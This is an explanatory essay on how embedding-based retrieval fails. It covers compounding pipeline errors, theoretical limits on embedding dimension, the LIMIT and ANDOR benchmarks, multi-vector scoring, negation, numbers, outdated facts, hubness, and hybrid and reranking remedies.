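No step fails more than 15% of the time, but the whole chain fails for almost a third of questions. A perfect index would raise the overall success rate only to 73%, while improving reranking to 95% would raise it to 77%. A question that needs two facts from two separate searches has to get through the first three steps twice. If the model then reads both passages correctly 90% of the time, the overall success rate is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 53%.

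The multiplication assumes the steps are independent, but in real systems they may not be. If a second search were independent of the first, it would also succeed 77% of the time in this example. In an agentic test by Wang and colleagues, about two-thirds of retries after a failed search also failed. A question that is hard to match with its passage probably stays hard to match after slight rewording.

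A model can also answer correctly after the search has failed. In the same test, a 30-billion-parameter model using exact search gave 233 correct answers from its own knowledge because the store didn't contain the information. With HNSW, the number rose to 258. These extra answers hid part of the damage from missed passages. When Wang and colleagues counted only answers that relied on retrieved text, accuracy was 55.5% with exact search, 54.2% with a cluster index and 53.0% with HNSW.

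## Can one vector per document retrieve every relevant set?

In principle, one vector per document can retrieve every relevant set if each question has only a few relevant documents, because embeddings of ordinary length have enough dimensions to rank any such set first. Trained encoders still often fail, even with 46 documents and questions as simple as "Who likes apples?". For questions with hundreds of relevant documents, geometry also limits retrieval, because the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents have to lie close together.

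All this concerns single-vector retrieval, which ranks documents by the dot product of one query embedding with one embedding per document.

### Relevance as a table

Suppose a store holds short descriptions of four people, and each of six questions has two correct results.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who likes apples? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who likes chess? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
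| Who likes jazz? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Who likes tea? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who likes snow? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Who likes maps? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows contain every possible pair of the four people. An encoder has to give each person a vector so that, for each row, some query vector scores the two people marked 1 above the other two.

Two numbers per embedding aren't enough to answer all six questions. If all vectors have length 1, the people are points on a circle, and a query's two best matches are always neighbours on it. If the order around the circle is Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev, no query can have Ana and Cleo as its top two matches. With three numbers, the people can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A query vector that points midway between any two corners is closer to those two than to the others, so all six questions can retrieve the right pair.

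With n documents and k relevant ones per query, there are C(n, k) possible relevant sets. For a million documents and k = 2, that is about 500 billion sets. How many numbers, or dimensions, does an embedding need so that a query can retrieve any one of them?

### A minimum from packing spheres

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a minimum embedding dimension. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that every relevant document outscores every irrelevant one by a margin of at least 2γ. Without a margin, a tiny error in an embedding could change the ranking.

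1. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T. S contains some document i that isn't in T, and T contains some document j that isn't in S.
2. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ, where u_S and u_T are the query vectors and v_i and v_j are the document vectors.
3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so v_i − v_j has length at most 2. The two query vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
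4. Now draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. No two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls.

Each of the C(n, k) sets needs its own query vector, which gives

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they consider roughly standard for existing models, so the denominator is ln 11, or about 2.40. For a million documents and k = 2, the numerator is 26.9 and the minimum is 12 dimensions. For k = 100, the numerator is 1,018 and the minimum is 425.

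| Documents | k = 2 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 713 | 6,177 |

The size of the collection matters much less than the number of documents relevant to each query. Web-scale search mostly uses embeddings of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. By this measure, embeddings of these sizes can retrieve every pair of documents, but sets of a thousand are a problem.

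### How many dimensions are enough?

A lower bound on the number of dimensions doesn't show that this many is enough. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) worked out both the largest possible margin and the number of dimensions needed to achieve it.

If every set of k documents has to be retrievable from a large collection, the margin can't be much above 1/√k in any number of dimensions. A margin of 1/√k is possible if each document has its own dimension, which makes all the document vectors perpendicular. The query for a set then points equally towards its k members, so each of them scores 1/√k and every other document scores 0. The relevant scores can't all be higher with this arrangement, because the squared dot products of a length-1 vector with perpendicular length-1 vectors add up to at most 1, and that total is split among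 k documents.

For k = 100, the largest margin is therefore about 0.1. The k = 100 column above assumes a margin of 0.2, which no embedding of any length can achieve for more than about 25 relevant documents per query. Lowering the margin to 0.1 reduces the minimum for a million documents and k = 100 from 425 dimensions to 335.

One dimension per document is impractical, but Bangachev and colleagues proved that on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are enough to get close to the best margin, and that no smaller order is enough. In their main proof, they randomly project the document vectors onto fewer dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection roughly preserves the lengths of a large collection of vectors even when the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. They then show that every set still has a good query vector.

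This helps explain how embeddings of about 1,000 numbers can work for collections of billions of documents, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular length is enough. With the constants in the proof, keeping half of the best margin for pairs from a million documents would take millions of dimensions, more than one per document.

If the ranking only has to be correct, with no minimum margin, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. Mathematicians have known this since 1985 as a result about sign rank, the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can be positive for every 1 in a table and negative for every 0. The construction gives each document a different number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)). A query vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and its dot product with a document's vector is the polynomial's value at t. This value has to be positive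 for the k relevant documents and negative for all the others, so the polynomial needs to change sign at most 2k times, and a polynomial of degree 2k can do so at any chosen points.

Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev are at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The question about chess needs Ana and Cleo, and the polynomial −(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5) is positive only for those two. Its values at the four points are 1.875, −0.375, 0.375 and −1.875.

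The drawback is that the construction guarantees a margin of only about 10^−20 for pairs from 50,000 documents. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven significant digits, so rounding alone would scramble the ranking. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Weller and colleagues based their argument on sign rank, which for these tables depends on k and not on the number of documents. In the later version, they kept that argument in an appendix and made the margin bound their main result.

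### What the critical-n curve measures

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They left out the encoder and let an optimizer adjust the query and document vectors directly, with every pair of documents as a target. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimizer could no longer get every pair right, and they called that number of documents the critical n. It was 10 for 4 dimensions, 120 for 20 and 626 for 45. A cubic curve fits these points closely. Extrapolated far beyond them, the curve gives a critical n of 4 million for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They concluded that even the largest embeddings can't represent all combinations in web-scale search.

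Five dimensions are enough to separate every pair of documents from the rest, however many documents there are, so the extrapolation can't reflect a limit on what vectors can represent. It could still reflect a limit on what training finds. Bangachev and colleagues tested this by changing the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes.

The original experiment used the InfoNCE loss, which applies softmax to turn the documents' scores into shares that sum to 1. Raising one relevant document's score therefore reduces the share of every other relevant document. Suppose two relevant documents score 0.9 and 0.7, every irrelevant document scores at most 0.1, and the softmax has an inverse temperature of 50. The ranking is perfect, but in the version that Bangachev and colleagues analysed, the loss is about 10, because the higher-scoring document gets nearly all of the total. If both documents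 scored 0.7, the loss would be only 1.4. Training therefore pushes relevant scores to be equal, which a correct ranking doesn't require.

The alternative, a sigmoid loss, checks separately for each query-document pair whether the score is on the right side of a threshold. With this loss, the optimizer needed close to five dimensions in tests with up to 240 documents, almost regardless of how many there were. It also found larger margins than it did with InfoNCE in the same number of dimensions.

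The critical-n curve thus describes one optimizer with one loss. It may still matter in practice, since developers of text encoders almost never use the sigmoid loss, which Weller and colleagues say performs worse for text.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test how well real encoders perform. It has descriptions of 50,000 invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Every question has exactly two correct results. All the correct results come from the same 46 people, because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each question a different pair.

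| Search method | Recall@2 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| GritLM 7B | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |

The first four are single-vector encoders with 3,072 or 4,096 numbers per embedding. Even the best of them left more than four-fifths of the correct people out of the top 100. Scores on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, did not predict this. Of the six single-vector encoders compared, Qwen3 Embedding had the highest BEIR score but the second-lowest recall@100 on LIMIT.

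BM25 has in effect one dimension for every word in the collection, and on LIMIT the question and the right descriptions share a word. To remove that advantage, Weller and colleagues used a small version of the test, with only the 46 people, and replaced the things they like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, which put it below most of the single-vector encoders. Qwen3 Embedding's score fell by 39%.

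### Enough room, but no rule for using it

The small version also shows that a lack of dimensions can't explain the failures. In the experiment without an encoder, 12 dimensions were enough to get every pair among the 46 people right. Promptriever, the best single-vector encoder, uses 4,096 dimensions but put only 54% of the correct people in its top two. Even its top 20, nearly half of the collection, missed 2% of the correct people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 descriptions.

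Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on similar questions about other hobbies and foods, and its recall@10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. Unfamiliar text therefore doesn't explain the low scores either. When they trained the encoder on the test questions, recall@10 reached 98% or more. It could memorise a suitable arrangement of vectors but didn't learn a rule that worked on new questions.

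Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found the same pattern on ordinary search tests. They froze the document embeddings and used each question's known answers to search for the best possible query vector. The recall of these vectors shows how much recall the stored embeddings can support. They also fine-tuned encoders on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The table gives their results for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. For each question, recall is measured over as many top results as there are relevant documents.

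| Test | Best query vectors found | Fine-tuned, training questions | Fine-tuned, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| BRIGHT (average of 12 sets of hard questions) | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| TREC-COVID (research on the pandemic) | 74% | 58% | 47% |

TREC-COVID is the only test where the geometry clearly limited retrieval. Its questions have 494 relevant documents on average, which fits the theory that large relevant sets force small margins.

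The first column is a generous upper bound, because each of those query vectors has 2,560 adjustable numbers and was found by a search that used the right answers. An encoder must compute its vector from the words of the question alone, using the same rule for every question. The 100% for LIMIT shows that the stored embeddings don't prevent a perfect score, but it doesn't show that any encoder could achieve one.

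Wikum and colleagues also proved that such a rule can exist and still be very hard to learn. In their artificial search task, each query contains some of P possible keywords, and each document has a binary code. A hidden rule sets each bit of the target code according to whether the query contains an odd or even number of keywords from some subset. Swapping "insulated" for "lightweight" in a search for a waterproof jacket can flip many bits and lead to completely different documents.

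A small neural network can compute this rule and achieve perfect recall. But to do better than chance, a learner that sees the training data only through averages of limited precision needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with P. Gradient descent on batches of examples behaves like such a learner under certain conditions. A learner that can inspect individual examples can recover the rule from about 2P of them by solving linear equations. Wikum and colleagues describe the task as contrived, and human language isn't built on odd and even counts. The theorem shows that learning can be the bottleneck, but it doesn't explain the LIMIT scores.

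Longer embeddings help up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained encoders with 4 million to 1 billion parameters and embeddings of 32 to 28,672 dimensions. On questions like those in the training data, the error fell towards a floor as a power of the number of dimensions. For a model with 109 million parameters, doubling the dimensions cut the part of the error above the floor to about a quarter. Larger models in the same family had lower floors, 0.128 at 4 million parameters and 0.018 at 109 million. On tasks unlike the training data, the results were less regular, and longer embeddings sometimes did worse.

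Encoders also compute useful information that single-vector search doesn't use. A typical encoder produces a vector for every token and then merges them into one embedding. In *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a second network, a sparse autoencoder, represents each token's vector using 16 features chosen from 32,768. It learned these features from web text, without any search queries. As with words, a few features were very common and most were rare, so BM25 could treat them as a vocabulary.

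Clavié and colleagues report that this search outperformed the original single-vector search for both single-vector encoders they tried, with especially large gains on LIMIT. Because the features come from the token vectors, the result doesn't show that the merged embedding still contains the same information. It suggests that some of that information is lost when the encoder merges the token vectors or when the search compares the merged embeddings.

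### Keeping several vectors per document

Multi-vector retrieval avoids the merging step by storing an embedding for every token. To score a document, it finds the best match in the document for each query vector, then averages these best similarities:

score(Q, P) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_{q in Q} max_{p in P} q·p

Here Q is the set of query vectors, |Q| is their number, and P is the set of document vectors. ColBERT, introduced in 2020, popularized this approach.

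Taking a maximum before adding makes it easier to express requirements that combine "or" with "and". Suppose a shopper wants a denim jacket in black or cream. One jacket is black denim, and another is black and cream cotton. Counting the matching words gives each jacket two points. Scoring only the best match for each requirement gives the denim jacket 1 for colour and 1 for material, while the cotton one gets 1 and 0. The maximum acts as "or", and the sum acts as "and", since only a product that meets every requirement gets full marks.

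Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*. They consider queries with m requirements, each with 4m² acceptable options. Ranking all relevant documents first with one vector per document requires a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m. With multi-vector scoring, the total size of a document's vectors only has to grow like m^6, and the margin is 1/(2m²). In their construction, a document has one vector for each possible attribute, which marks that attribute as present or absent. The query has one vector per requirement, which points equally towards all the acceptable options.

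Earlier work had shown an exponential gap for reproducing multi-vector scores, which is a stricter requirement than ranking documents correctly. Agarwal and colleagues showed that single vectors of modest size can rank the documents correctly in that earlier example, so the example didn't settle the question for retrieval. Their own theorem is about growth and isn't a practical design, since their construction gives each document about 772 million vectors even with m = 2.

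For a practical test, they built a benchmark called ANDOR, with descriptions of 50,000 products. Each query names seven to nine requirements, such as colour, material and fit, and lists several acceptable values for each. Exactly two products meet all of them. More than half of the products are near misses that fail just one requirement of some query. The table shows how much higher multi-vector recall was than single-vector recall.

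| Comparison | Recall@2 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-ModernColBERT and the best single-vector model, neither fine-tuned | 81% higher | 87% higher |
| GTE-ModernColBERT and two single-vector models, all fine-tuned | 99% higher | 58% higher |
| Jina Embeddings v4 in its two modes, both fine-tuned | 105% higher | 62% higher |

The Jina comparison is the most informative, because the same network produces both kinds of embedding and the two modes were fine-tuned together. But like LIMIT, ANDOR mainly measures what encoders learn, and it doesn't demonstrate the theorem. Each test query has two relevant products, so single five-dimensional vectors could in principle rank them correctly, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

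The advantage depends on the task. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, a fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT got 99.8% on new LIMIT questions, compared with 7% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They suggest this is partly because multi-vector scoring can match the words of a question directly to words in a document. On BRIGHT, where questions and relevant documents often share few words, Qwen3 did better, averaging 25% compared with 18% for GTE-ModernColBERT. The two models differ in much more than their scoring, so these results don't isolate the effect of using several vectors.

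Storing a vector for every token takes much more space than storing one per passage. Both multi-vector models in the ANDOR test use 128 numbers per token, so a 100-token passage takes 12,800 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a typical single embedding. At 32 bits per number, ten million such passages fill 512 gigabytes instead of 41, although quantization can shrink both. Scoring computation grows by an even larger factor, because comparing a 10-token query with one passage takes 1,000 dot products of 128 numbers each, or 128,000 multiplications instead of 1,024.

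MUVERA reduces the computation by converting each set of token vectors into one long vector whose dot products approximate the multi-vector scores. This can work when approximate scores are good enough, but for the queries in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, any single vector that preserves the ranking has to be exponentially long.

### How common are such queries?

None of these studies measured how often real users ask questions that need many overlapping sets of documents. The closest evidence is Weller and colleagues' comparison of test collections. For each question, they added up how much its relevant documents overlap with those of every other question. On LIMIT the average total is 28.5, because each question shares one of its two people with about 85 others, and each overlap counts as one third. The average is 0 for Natural Questions, 0.11 for HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts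 from two articles) and 0.42 for SciFact. The highest value outside LIMIT is 0.59, for a set of searches with detailed instructions.

Standard tests therefore seldom require the same document to appear in many different combinations. This may be due more to how the tests are built than to what users search for, since labelling relevant documents is expensive and most test collections have few queries. QUEST, for example, has 3,357 queries for 325,000 documents. One is "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and a user could combine almost any two categories in the same way.

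Online shoppers regularly combine requirements like those in ANDOR. A shop that keeps colour and material in separate database fields can filter on them exactly, without embeddings, but it can't do this for details that appear only in free-text descriptions. AI agents may also make these queries more common, because they often combine many conditions in one search. Questions in BrowseComp, a test for browsing agents, have five or more conditions.

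A question about a single fact usually needs only one or two passages, and failures on LIMIT are a weak guide to how well a system will find them. The risk is greater when a user wants a complete list, such as every contract that mentions either of two suppliers. The list may contain hundreds of documents, which leaves little margin, and the combination of suppliers may never have appeared in the encoder's training data.

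## Is a nearby passage a relevant or true one?

A passage whose embedding lies close to a question's is usually about the same subject, but it may not answer the question, and it may be false or out of date. Embedding search ranks passages by a single similarity score, and that score doesn't show whether a passage has any of these problems.

### One question, four passages

Suppose someone asks in 2026, "Who is the head of the World Health Organization?" and the store holds four passages.

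| Passage | Same topic | Names a head | True when written | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The head of the World Health Organization serves a five-year term." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "The head of the World Health Organization is António Guterres." | yes | yes | no | no |
| "The head of the World Health Organization is Margaret Chan." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus took over the UN's health agency in 2017." | yes | yes | yes | yes |

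Only the passage about Tedros helps answer the question, because Guterres has never been WHO director-general and Chan left the post in 2017. But the Tedros passage shares the fewest words with the question, so any of the others could be the nearest.

Researchers have tested these failures separately. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested usefulness with questions such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" One document repeated the game's title three times but didn't name the publisher. The other named Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. Even the best encoders preferred the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The test was deliberately adversarial and the encoders are now old, but it shows how much repeating a name can raise a document's ranking.

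*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) used a language model to replace the decisive fact in each of 1,000 correct answers with a plausible error, keeping the style and sentence structure. The right and wrong versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

Code is easy to check for correctness because it can be run. For *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) wrote descriptions of 939 functions and stored a working version of each, nearly always with four copies that each had one small bug. The best encoder ranked the working version in the top ten every time, but first only 33.1% of the time. Picking at random from the five versions would be right 20% of the time.

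### What contrastive training rewards

Developers usually train encoders by contrastive learning. Each query comes with a passage that should match it, and other passages serve as negatives, which should not match. A common loss is InfoNCE, the softmax loss described earlier:

L = −ln [exp(β s⁺) / Σ_j exp(β s_j)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and the matching passage. The fraction is that passage's share of a total that also includes all the negatives.

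For the query "Which box is locked?" with β = 20, the matching passage, "The box is locked", might score 0.80, and 99 negatives on other subjects might score 0.10 each. The matching passage then has 99.99% of the total, so the loss is almost zero. "The box is unlocked" might score 0.79, but it doesn't affect the loss unless it is among the negatives. If a developer adds it, the matching passage's share drops to 55%, the loss rises to 0.60, and training starts to separate the two sentences. Negatives chosen for their similarity to the right answer are called hard negatives.

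The choice of matching pairs used in training also matters. Contriever, one of the encoders that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, was trained on pairs of segments cut from the same document. This training rewards a shared subject, whether or not one segment answers a question about the other. On average, Contriever scored passages containing the answer slightly lower than similar passages without it. Encoders trained on real questions with labelled passages did better.

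### Negation

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a notice about Fulbright grants. Adding "not" to "additional funding may be available" produced a sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, while a harmless change of two words gave 0.96.

This can have serious consequences when software relies on the score. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a program that checked whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing and raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. The program missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite, in an instruction for patients with chest tightness, changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

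Frias found that much of embeddings' apparent failure to represent negation comes from wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while a faithful restatement may change nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons. The encoder in the audited program did no better than chance. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten pairs.

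In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) also found that encoders register negation. They made one change to an English sentence and checked whether encoders placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Encoders had more trouble when the change swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". Accuracy was about 16% lower for paragraphs with one changed sentence than for single sentences.

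Search is harder because a question gives the encoder less to match than a full translation does. NevIR, a test of negation in search, pairs documents that differ only in a negation and has one question for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so guessing scores 25%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof et al., 2025) reports scores of 6.5% to 39.0% for single-vector encoders. Many did worse than guessing because they preferred the same document for both questions. Negation moves an embedding, but often not far enough to change the ranking. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that, in encoders that match text to sounds, negating a detail moved the text's embedding only 30% as far as replacing the content.

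If the signal is weak but present, a program can amplify it. *NSFL* (2026) scores each document against the negated question and its positive version, then doubles the first score and subtracts the second. With invented scores:

| Document | "Which box is locked?" | "Which box is not locked?" | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The box is locked" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 × 0.78 − 0.80 = 0.76 |
| "The box is unlocked" | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2 × 0.77 − 0.75 = 0.79 |

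The plain scores for the negated question rank the locked box first, and amplifying them moves the unlocked box to the top. Amplification raised accuracy on NevIR's pairs by 19% to 25%, but it requires a positive version of every negated question.

### Numbers, names and dates

Encoders do worse with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen encoders on questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers, such as "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. They averaged 62% on numbers such as 0.5 and were at chance on four-digit numbers.

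A nearby passage may give the wrong number, partly because embeddings reflect how a number is written more than how large it is. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found this in 19 of 24 models. Training models to find sentences that contradict each other doesn't necessarily fix it. The models in *MOLDCAST* (2026) were built for that task, but they treat the difference between "about 1,200" and "1,250" as just as much of a contradiction as the difference between "1,200" and "9,000".

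Names cause two kinds of error. A search may find the right name but the wrong information. In an example from *Embedding Subspace Partitioning for Dynamic Multi-Objective Retrieval* (2026), a query about Martin Luther King's speeches returns a passage about his birthday. A search may also confuse two people or companies. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) points out that records of different businesses can score as similar because they share a name or location, while two records of the same business may look different because one uses abbreviations. Training on hard negatives substantially improved the search for duplicate records.

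Old and new versions of a fact are especially hard to tell apart, because the question usually gives no hint of the answer. "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about the cyclist's current team about equally well. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, stored every version of 468 such facts. Cosine search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions, and BM25 for 59.2%. The store held about two versions of each fact, so cosine search did about as well as chance. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated passages can also overturn answers the model would get right without retrieval.

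Sometimes the correction isn't near the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a search of 2,300 documents for information about a software vulnerability. The original warning ranked near the top, but the note announcing the fix ranked 420th because it described a "release" and a version number instead of the vulnerability. A system that read only the top results would report that the flaw had not been fixed.

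### Arbitrary cosines and hubs

In some models, the cosine between two vectors is arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommendation models, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their two vectors. If a user has the vector (8, 1) and two films have (1, 2) and (1, −2), the dot products are 10 and 6, and the cosine between the films is −0.6. Dividing the first number in every user vector by 4 and multiplying the first number in every film vector by 4 changes the user to (2, 1) and the films to (4, 2) and (4, −2). The dot products are still 10 and 6, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine between the films is now 0.6.

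Steck and colleagues proved that rescaling can make cosine similarities arbitrary if training penalises only the size of the product of the two sets of vectors. Penalising each set separately fixes the cosines. They warn of similar effects in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models. An encoder trained on cosine similarity avoids this problem because rescaling would change its training loss. The proof therefore doesn't show that text search by cosine is arbitrary in general, but it is a reason to search with the similarity measure used in training.

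Hubness, another geometric problem, does affect text embeddings. A hub is an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of a great many queries. An embedding close to the average of the whole collection is moderately close to almost everything, so it can rank above more specific passages. In a 2010 study, Radovanović and colleagues found hubs in many kinds of data, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that the imbalance grows with the number of dimensions. Other passages rarely appear in results. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that these tend to be about niche subjects, which popular ones crowd out.

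*HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case of hubness with 6,980 queries on 100,000 web passages. In one version of an experimental encoder, 97.45% of the passages never reached any query's top ten. At least 30% had to be left out because there were only 69,800 places, but just 2,550 passages filled all the places, about 27 each. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists more than ten methods for reducing hubness. Several lower an item's score if it is also close to many other queries.

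### Does a location refer to anything?

Whether Guterres heads the World Health Organization depends on events in Geneva, not on how close one sentence is to another in a learned space. This raises the question whether positions in that space can be about such events.

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols can mean something within a system, rather than only to the people who interpret them. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the world through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then learn "zebra" from its description as a horse with stripes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's vector grounding problem is the equivalent for language models, namely what would make one of a model's internal vectors refer to Paris, rather than merely relate to other vectors.

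One answer is that the relations between vectors match the relations between things. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used a linear formula to estimate the latitude and longitude of real places from the internal vectors of Llama 2 models. Models trained only on text had learned something like a map. The argument is that if such a map is detailed enough, only the real arrangement of places will fit it, so each point refers to the place it fits.

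The opposing view is that text supplies only relations among words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

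Geometry supports part of this objection. Rotating an entire embedding space leaves every dot product, and therefore every search result, unchanged. A location therefore means nothing by itself, and any reference must come from relations between locations or from something outside the space. Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted their formula to known coordinates, so the researchers arguably supplied the link between the model's map and the Earth.

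A common reply is that the text is already linked to Paris, because people who had dealt with the city wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this causal connection is necessary for reference but not enough. In their view, a model's internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training shaped it to do so. They argue that human feedback can meet this condition, since it rewards a model for being right about the world, and that the model needs neither a camera nor a body. By this standard, there is little reason to think that an encoder trained only to give similar vectors to segments of the same document refers to the world, because its training never rewarded it for being right about anything outside the text.

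Even if embeddings do refer, that wouldn't make a nearby passage true. The sentence about Guterres couldn't be false if it didn't refer to him.

### How far can other methods correct the ranking?

Hybrid search combines embeddings with word matching. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a typical setup, with a word index for questions that name their subject and embeddings for questions that only describe it. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested a version that matches sequences of letters. Embeddings can connect "OKC" to "Oklahoma City", while letter matching connects the misspelling "Montegomery" to "Montgomery". On average, taking 60 candidates from embeddings alone worked as well as taking 30 from each method, but accuracy fell by about a point on place names given without a country or region.

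Word matching can also improve relevance. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested search with queries describing changes to software. For one set of queries, embedding search ranked a test file first 59% of the time, compared with 34% for BM25, a word-matching method. A test file is about the right feature, but it may not contain the code that needs changing. But hybrid search, which combines embeddings with word matching, helps little with negation or outdated facts, because the right and wrong passages share nearly all their words. TF-IDF, another word-matching method, scored only 2.0% on NevIR, which tests negation.

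Reranking helps more with negation because the reranker reads the question and the passage together. On NevIR, van den Elsen and colleagues measured 65.2% for the best dedicated reranker and 77.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, against 39.0% for the best single-vector encoder. Newer language models may well do better. Fine-tuning an encoder on NevIR's training questions raised its score to about 50%, but it badly damaged the encoder's ordinary search results and didn't help with questions that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Multi-vector scoring isn't a general remedy either. *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks* (Ghosh, David and Chatterjee, 2026) found that its scores fell by 86% to 97% on long, rambling queries.

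A reranker needs some way to check whether a passage is correct. In Kapoor and Khan's test, the working function was always in the top ten, so a reranker that ran the code could have put it first every time. To check the sentence about Guterres, a reranker would need the relevant facts, either from its training or from another source.

Detecting outdated facts requires dates, which programs can store as metadata with each passage. Murshed took the two nearest statements and put the newer one first, which raised the share of questions with the current fact on top from 46.4% to 92.5%. The share fell to 73.7% when later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", because the search had trouble finding them. Sorting a larger pool by date can also put a newer but less relevant passage first, as *When Old Facts Return* (2026) points out. A stricter approach is to remove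 replaced facts before searching. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a model that had to answer gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary RAG, and at most 3% of the time after this filtering.

The newest passage isn't always the right one, since a question may be about the past. For questions such as who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017, Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, trained a small network to score how well the dates in a passage fit the dates in a question. They then combined this with the usual similarity:

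score = (1 − α) · similarity + α · time match

With α = 0.6, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 29.2% to 38.5% for one encoder on one set of questions about changing facts. On another set, the right passages appeared in the top five less often for all four encoders tested. The best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 across the three test sets, so no single value is an obvious choice for a system that handles mixed questions.

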